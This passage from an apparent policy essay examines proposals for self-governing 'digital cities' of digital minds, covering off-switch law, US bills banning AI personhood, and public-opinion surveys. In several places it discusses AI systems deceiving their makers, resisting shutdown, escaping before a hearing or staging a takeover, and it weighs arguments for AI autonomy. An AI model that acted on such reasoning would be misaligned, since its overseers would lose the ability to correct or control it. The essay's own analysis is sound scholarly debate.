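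Even a genuine departure might not hurt the rulers. Shulman and Bostrom note that whoever deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully developed copy of a newer one. A human city of a million might take years to recover if 100,000 people left. A digital city could replace that many the same afternoon by copying residents who stayed. Those who stayed would tend to be more contented, so each wave of departures would leave the rulers with a more docile population.

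*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers rights for digital beings, including the option to be turned off on request. This option would let a resident escape misery when no other computer would take it, but the rulers could easily replace that resident.

The best reply is that exit could work better for digital minds than for humans if the charter protected it. Human migrants leave behind homes, friends and careers. Bostrom and Shulman think a mind can move from one computer to another and survive in the sense that matters to it. If so, a whole neighbourhood could leave together overnight. The charter would have to make the city delete what the leavers left behind and bar it for, say, a year from filling their places with copies, so that the rulers would again lose something when residents left.

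It still might not cost enough. Beijing did not reverse course when Hongkongers left for Britain.

### When the zone is stronger than its host

Shenzhen, Dubai's financial centre and Próspera have all been far weaker than the states that created them, which is why much of the thinking about charter cities concerns how to protect the zone. If the residents are digital, the host state might eventually need protection from the zone.

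The philosopher John Rawls used the term "circumstances of justice" for the conditions under which people have reason to live by shared principles of justice. One condition is that people live at the same time in the same territory. Another is that their abilities are similar enough that nobody can dominate the rest, and anyone's plans can fail if the others unite against them. Someone strong enough to take what they wanted would have no selfish reason to accept a compromise. Resources must also be moderately scarce, because people would have little need to cooperate if there were plenty of everything, and cooperation would break down if there were far too little.

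Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that these circumstances would hold between humans and artificial persons. Even an AI system with roughly human abilities could easily split into many agents and exist indefinitely. Such systems would compete with humans for energy but not for food or housing, so the two groups might not depend on each other enough to need common rules. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think artificial persons could cooperate fairly but worry that such persons might not need to, and they cite Aristotle's remark that a god has no need to live in a city.

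This may underestimate how vulnerable digital minds would be. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a security breach in a digital society could lead to mass murder or the alteration of everyone's mind, and that a single attack could exploit a flaw that many minds share. Digital minds would also need power stations and chip factories, which human states might control at first. They would depend less on those states as they acquired their own facilities.

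*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* suggests that humans keep bargains out of habit as well as interest, partly because they evolved among others of similar strength whom they would meet again. Humans have rarely shown animals similar consideration when they wanted forest land or meat. If digital minds became much more powerful than humans, humans would be in the animals' position.

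To address this, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to preserve protections for humans and would design their successors to want the same. That might work, but engineering residents' preferences to make them loyal also makes their consent hard to trust. This seems to be the deepest difficulty in the analogy with charter cities, because human migrants arrive with preferences that nobody chose for them.

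Speed makes the difference in power harder to manage. At 100 times human speed, a four-year electoral term would last 400 subjective years. Holding elections every fifteen days would shorten the term to about four subjective years, but the host's ministers would then have to deal with some 25 successive governments a year. A factor of 100 is cautious, since Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than humans with enough hardware.

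Fast societies might also be unstable by human standards. If a digital society ran a hundred times faster than human society and had one revolution in every hundred years of its own time, its human neighbours would see one a year. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that nobody could expect to live out a normal human lifespan safely unless institutions became far more stable than any in history. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) raises the question of whether human law would stay sovereign over minds that could plan and act at speeds far beyond human understanding.

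A speed limit is the simplest remedy. Digital minds don't have to run fast, so a charter could require residents to run at human speed whenever they governed or dealt with outsiders. Residents would lose time to live, because a mind that could live a hundred years in one calendar year would live only one at human speed.

### The case for autonomy

There is still a moral reason for self-government. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), an imaginary company called OpenMind creates Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She lives under laws and economic arrangements that others have made. She can't vote, own property or sign contracts, and the company doesn't let her express political views in case she annoys its customers. It looks after her welfare only when doing so is profitable. Emma would be wronged even if her life were comfortable, because she would still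 have no say in the rules.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would add that people don't get to decide whether someone like Emma deserves respect. An AI system that meets their test for personhood can make claims on others, even when admitting this is inconvenient. They regard creating such persons as a separate choice, which society could still decline to make, so the argument is strong for minds like Emma but isn't a reason to create them.

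The second reason for autonomy is peace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that digital people who can pursue their goals openly have less to gain from deceiving humans or seizing power. A separate jurisdiction might help more than a few scattered rights, because it would give digital people something of their own to lose. But the paper also warns that freedoms could let AI systems start a takeover from a stronger position. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the minds want things they can get by trade.

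Bostrom and Shulman argue that there would be plenty for both humans and digital minds. They consider giving 99.99 percent of all resources to digital minds that are extremely good at turning resources into well-being, and 0.01 percent to humans. Someone who cares only about total well-being would find this almost as good as giving those minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich.

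The second half of that claim depends entirely on growth. World output is now about $120 trillion a year, and 0.01 percent of it would give each human about $1.50. The economy would have to grow ten-thousandfold before that share matched what humans have today. Until then, the two groups would compete for much the same electricity and land, and a host would be foolish to rely on growth that hadn't happened yet.

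### The case for keeping human control first

Many people who work on AI safety think any talk of autonomy is premature. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) name four prominent examples: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Harari, who warned of an "AI-state". All four worry that rights would make it harder to shut down a system that turned out to be dangerous. Legislators in several American states have considered bills that would rule out AI personhood.

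The worry is stronger for a separate jurisdiction than for rights under ordinary law. If a dangerous system lived in a self-governing city, the judges deciding whether to switch it off might also be digital minds, perhaps even copies of it.

Acting too soon may also be harder to correct than waiting too long. A government that waited could free digital minds later and try to compensate them, but a city founded too soon might be strong enough to refuse any change. Bostrom and Shulman, who are sympathetic to digital minds, accept extra restrictions until law enforcement can cope with dangerous AI systems. They suggest saving copies of the restricted systems so that society can compensate them once the danger has passed.

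This is a good argument for caution, but waiting also has victims. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if companies treat digital minds as they now treat software, they may constantly delete old versions and replace them with better ones. Vast numbers of minds could live and die in the meantime, and compensation would reach only those whose files somebody had kept. It is also unclear who would declare the danger over. The companies and governments in control would get free labour until then, so they would have a strong incentive to say the danger remained.

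Control meant to contain AI systems' hostility might create some of it. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that forcing AI systems to comply gives them an incentive to deceive their makers.

### The case for one constitution

A third view is that humans and digital minds should live under the same basic law. Sekatskaya proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract", in which both sides keep to common terms because both gain from them. The idea is attractive when the parties have similar strength, but it faces the same doubts about power as Rawls's theory. The contract would also need a rule for whether a mind can sign on behalf of copies that don't exist yet.

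Alexander and Simon argue that American law could treat an AI system as a person and still require it to have an off-switch. They ask what the law should do if someone builds a system that qualifies as a person. They say that today's language models don't qualify and that they aren't recommending that anyone build systems that would.

Their answer depends on the difference between a natural person and a company. A state creates a company and can dissolve it, so an AI whose only legal personality comes from a company has no firm right to exist. Próspera sells AI agents this kind of personality. A state merely recognises natural persons, for example by registering a birth, and modern law doesn't let it withdraw that recognition at will. If an AI were a natural person, shutting it down would mean balancing its right to continued existence against humans' right to protection from catastrophic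 harm.

Courts already balance rights of this kind when they approve quarantine, pretrial detention or involuntary treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Alexander and Simon think a reversible off-switch belongs with these measures, as long as someone saves the system's weights (the learned numbers that define it) and its current state. On many theories of identity, pausing a mind and restarting it later does not kill it. A switch that permanently deletes the mind would be much harder to justify.

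They also challenge the assumption that a system without rights is easier to stop. Its owner would have less paperwork, but the system would have more reason to resist. They compare stopping a system with rights to a police officer bringing in a cooperative suspect, and stopping one without rights to defusing a minefield in a hailstorm. The comparison is persuasive if the system with rights believes that the shutdown is temporary. If promises to switch it back on had been broken a few times, it might resist as hard as a system without rights.

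The hearing procedure would need some changes for fast minds. If a suspect system ran at 100 times human speed during a three-week hearing, it would have the equivalent of nearly six years to prepare an escape. The authorities would therefore have to suspend it before the hearing. That is easier to defend than locking up a human before trial, because the suspended mind would not experience the wait.

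An off-switch for an entire city would be harder to fit into this framework, because courts normally detain people for what they have done or are individually likely to do, and most residents of a dangerous city might be harmless. Quarantine is the closest precedent, since it can confine a whole district, including its healthy residents. But doctors can explain how a disease spreads and when the danger will end, and nobody could yet do the same for a hostile faction that might be copying itself through a data centre.

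A shared constitution would also have to divide voting power between humans and digital minds, which is the problem that made separation attractive. Digital minds with equal votes would eventually control taxes and property law for humans as well, but giving them less voting power would make them second-class citizens in their own country. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject simply extending human rights and duties to artificial persons, because these suit beings with one body and one life. They expect a community of very different kinds of persons to need new principles.

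The three positions can be partly combined. The host's constitution could recognise digital minds as persons, forbid anyone to delete them and set the rules for suspending them. The digital city could govern everything that concerned only its residents. Dubai divides power with its financial district in a similar way. But control over copying would be hard to assign to either government. Copying changes the city's population and therefore its power, so the host would want to control it. The residents would want to control it too, because the number of copies determines who governs them.

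## Surveys, interviews and laws: would people accept a digital jurisdiction?

Any country that shared power with a digital city would need its citizens to tolerate the arrangement. Pollsters don't seem to have asked about such a city, but they have asked whether AI systems that can feel should have rights and freedom. Four American states have also passed laws against AI personhood, and some politicians and AI companies have said how much control humans should keep. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, which is a serious gap because the first country to host a digital city may well be somewhere else.

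### Duties, protection and freedom

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked respondents to imagine being confident that an AI system had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel, and to say what rights and duties it should have. About 340 members of the public and 230 researchers answered each question in the table. Answers not shown in the table were neutral or "don't know".

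| An AI system that can feel should | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Researchers: agree | Researchers: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for its actions | 77% | 10% | 74% | 13% |
| Have computing rights, such as energy and maintenance | 49% | 29% | 35% | 40% |
| Have legal protection from harm | 48% | 28% | 57% | 19% |
| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 48% | 29% | 49% |
| Act freely, outside others' control | 33% | 51% | 29% | 57% |

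A digital city would offer its residents mainly the two things at the bottom of the table. Doubts about whether machines can feel don't explain the opposition, because respondents were told to assume that they could. But respondents were judging an AI that could "act freely and not be under the control of others", whereas residents of a chartered city might be subject to inspections and a population cap. Some of those who said no might accept an AI living under those limits.

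The Sentience Institute, an American research group, found in 2021 that 58 percent of adults supported a global ban on developing sentient AI, while 37 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. A late 2024 survey of 1,099 adults, which Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis describe in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026), found that support for a ban had reached 66 percent of those with an opinion. Someone can consistently oppose making sentient machines and want rights for any that exist. Such a person might accept a city for existing digital minds but object if it started making new ones.

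Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis also ran their survey on Prolific, the online platform that supplied Dreksler and colleagues' public sample. Only 57 percent of the Prolific respondents supported a ban. They showed less moral concern for AI than the nationally representative sample, but saw less risk from it. Less concern would tend to lower support for an AI's freedom and less perceived risk would tend to raise it, so the 33 percent in the table could be too high or too low.

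Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient did more to make readers care about AI, while describing it as autonomous did more to make them feel threatened. A campaign for a digital city could hardly avoid talking about autonomy. However, reading about autonomy didn't change which policies people supported, so the added sense of threat might not lose the campaign many votes.

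Americans are uneasy about AI in general. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

### Experts who would rather wait

Between February and April 2026, researchers interviewed 29 experts about how society should govern digital minds. Almost all opposed passing laws now. A few had mixed views, and one supported legislation of some kind. The experts generally agreed that today's AI systems should not have rights.

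All 27 people who discussed the American bills against AI personhood had concerns about them. Some thought a ban could harm AI systems and humans by preventing trade that would benefit both. Others objected to legislatures ruling on a scientific question about consciousness. Many doubted that the bills would matter much.

The interviewers chose people whose work suggested they would have useful views, so the group probably took digital minds more seriously than most experts do. If even these people think it is too early to legislate, few experts are likely to press a government to grant a charter.

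The experts also preferred building institutions quietly to campaigning in public, because loud advocacy could backfire. This is sensible advice for researchers but risky for a host government. People in Crawfish Rock said they learned only late that the development next door would have its own government, and opponents of a digital city could make the same complaint if its host planned it quietly.

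Meditations on Digital Minds warns that making digital minds full participants in markets and the legal system too early could harm human interests and provoke a backlash. It suggests that early laws might do better to focus on preventing the creation of digital minds.

### Laws against AI personhood

Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho was the first to pass one, in 2022. Under the law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho", and neither shall animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements". AI was almost an afterthought, since the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights.

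North Dakota followed in 2023. The bill's sponsor, Cole Christensen, said he wanted to protect the rights of human beings (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023). Utah passed its ban in 2024. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's definitions and share a list of eleven excluded categories that also includes weather and astronomical objects (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026).

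Tennessee's law, from April 2026, applies only to machines. It excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and every type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code. It passed the House 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Because the law covers any software program, it would presumably also exclude a working software copy of a human brain.

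The sponsors have very different reasons. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites AI chief executives, chatbots on election ballots and deaths linked to AI companions. Ohio's sponsor cited the Christian doctrine that humans bear God's image. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, comparing AI to a hammer, which also has no rights. He also wanted to stop companies from blaming AI for their accidents. These sponsors are Republicans, but Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, announced a similar bill in September 2026, as James reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). Her bill would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

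The enacted laws change little for now, because no AI system has rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which goes to court on behalf of animals, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further. They declare AI systems non-sentient or not conscious, and bar them from things such as marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm. The ban on bearing responsibility is aimed at today's companies, which might escape liability if a court could blame their software. It may therefore not conflict with the survey, in which 77 percent wanted an AI that can feel to answer for its actions.

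None of these laws or bills has an expiry date, though a later legislature could repeal any of them. A large majority in one vote also doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law. Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but by June the state had enacted almost no AI rules. Maynard may try again, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Such votes may also exaggerate public hostility to AI rights, because legislators risk nothing by opposing those rights while so few voters care about the subject.

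### Whether one state's ban could stop another's city

The Idaho and Tennessee bans apply only to those states' own laws, so neither could stop another state from creating a digital jurisdiction. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that American states have broad discretion over which entities get legal personhood.

Delaware may soon use this discretion. In a July 2026 commentary for Fortune, its secretary of state and the head of a software firm called Norm Ai proposed a new kind of company, the "artificial intelligence company". An AI agent would run it from day to day within a supervised trial scheme. The company could own property, take on obligations and go to court in its own name, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Its only member would be a human or an ordinary company, as The Innovation Attorney explains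 in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*. A bill will probably go to Delaware's legislature in 2027. Like the companies that Próspera offers to AI agents, this would let an agent do business but give it no part in making law.

One state's ban could still cause trouble for a digital city in another. Under the US Constitution, a state generally has to enforce another state's court judgments even if the law behind them conflicts with its own, but it is much freer to refuse to apply another state's statutes. Suppose Delaware recognised digital residents as persons, and one of them won $10,000 from an Idaho firm in a Delaware court. Idaho would probably have to enforce the judgment. If the resident sued in Idaho instead, the court might well dismiss the case because Idaho law does not treat the plaintiff as a person.

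Residents could also lose their legal status by moving to machines in another jurisdiction. If a fire forced them to run for a week on rented computers in Tennessee, they would not be persons under that state's law, and deleting them there might legally count only as damage to somebody's software. The city would therefore have to choose the location of its backups as carefully as that of its main computers.

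A state also can't hand over powers it doesn't have. A digital city in Delaware would remain under federal tax and criminal law unless Congress exempted it, much as Dubai needed a federal constitutional amendment to set up its financial district. Congress could also ban AI personhood nationwide, but none of these laws would bind a foreign host.

### Official positions on human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. A commitment to permanent human control would leave little room for a city of self-governing digital minds. A host country could perhaps argue that humans still had control if they held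 the off-switch, but Burnham's audience would probably expect more.

Anthropic's position leaves more room for change. In January 2026 the company published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Under it, Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic wants this because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. That reason would weaken if developers could reliably check a model's values.

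Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability and autonomy, and would require the models to accept shutdown. Microsoft had not yet used it in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027.

Company rules like these matter because a digital city's first residents would most likely come from AI companies. A model trained to accept human control might be a very safe citizen, but it might also never ask to govern itself, even if it had a good claim to do so. Few people would then see a need for a digital city.

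Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, want human control to be permanent. They argue that giving AI almost any rights, including by allowing companies with no humans in them, would gradually lead to humans losing power. They would require natural persons to control AI systems, and they recommend designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. The second proposal is more promising, because a developer who followed it successfully would avoid creating anyone with a strong claim to freedom. But it would not help conscious digital minds that already exist.

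### What Honduras suggests about a backlash

Some of the main causes of the backlash against the ZEDEs don't apply to digital minds, which would also provoke fears that the ZEDEs did not.

| Cause of opposition | In Honduras | With a digital city |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over powers of government | The main legal objection | Would recur, probably more strongly |
| An imposed founding | Congress dismissed judges who had blocked the first law | Would recur if the host avoided a public vote |
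| Outside owners | An American company | Would recur if an AI company or foreign investors owned the machines |
| Lost tax | Low local rates and a small share for the state | Would recur if the host gave tax breaks |
| Lost land | Fears of expropriation, and a dispute over indigenous territory | Mostly limited to sites for data centres and power lines |
| Strain on electricity and water | A lesser complaint | Probably the main local complaint |
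| Fear that newcomers will outnumber or replace people | Not a major issue | New |
| Doubt that the residents are persons at all | Absent | New |

As in Honduras, the opposition has come first. American legislators have banned AI personhood before any digital population has asked for it. In North Dakota, Christensen said groups such as the World Economic Forum were pushing to "phase out Congress, phase out the state legislatures", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*. That is a conspiracy theory, whereas Honduras did transfer powers of government to a zone founded by a foreign company. But both cases involve a fear that outsiders will replace elected government, and a digital city would give people with that fear a real example to cite.

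More Americans oppose having a new data centre nearby than support it. In a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them. Texas Scorecard reports that 65 percent of 1,397 adults in a March Quinnipiac poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, with electricity costs and water use the leading reasons. These answers are probably a better guide to behaviour than answers about sentient machines, because data centres already exist and people know what they pay for electricity.

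A digital city could need a lot of power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the hypothetical mind that spends 40 cents an hour on electricity would draw four kilowatts continuously. A million such minds would need four gigawatts, about as much as three million American homes.

Jobs would be a harder issue for a digital city than they were for the zones in Honduras, whose supporters could at least promise work to the neighbours. Digital residents might compete with the neighbours for work. In the Annenberg survey, 41 percent of employed people were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. Neighbours would also fear being outvoted by a population that could double in a month. A promise that the residents would vote only in their own city might not reassure people who expected that promise to change.

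The doubt about personhood could be the most damaging new objection. Próspera's critics attacked its owners but never denied that its residents were people. A digital city's opponents could say that it had no residents, only software that a company used to avoid taxes and lawsuits, and they would sometimes be right. The legislators who worry about liability are already close to making this argument.

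A host country could avoid some of the trouble in Honduras, where the zones came after a coup and the dismissal of judges. It could hold a referendum before signing the charter, let the public own part of the data centre, and require the city to pay for its own power stations. A firm limit on copying would help with fears about how many digital minds there would be, but only if people believed that someone could enforce it.

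Even so, a democracy that proposed a self-governing digital city in the next few years would probably face a backlash, and opponents might well block the city before it opened. Legal protection for digital minds would have a better chance, since more people supported it than opposed it. An authoritarian host, like Dubai, could ignore most of this opposition, but the residents would depend heavily on one ruler's goodwill.

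This forecast is uncertain because people may not behave as they say they would towards minds they have never met. Dreksler and colleagues warn that many respondents had hardly thought about the subject, and that answers about one issue don't show how people would weigh it against others. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) adds that attitudes will probably shift as the technology advances. Forecasters have also misjudged public opinion before. Ahead of the Sentience Institute's 2021 survey, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected about 25 percent of Americans to support a ban on sentient AI and 14 percent to support legal rights for it, but both figures turned out to be more than twice as high.

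Opinion could therefore move a long way in either direction. People who had spent years with an AI companion might campaign for its freedom, while a serious attack by an AI system could end the discussion for a decade. A small, successful city might win over its neighbours, as Stockholm's trial of a congestion charge won over voters. If that vote had gone the other way, Stockholm could have simply stopped charging, but a host that lost a vote on a digital city would still have to decide what to do with its digital residents.
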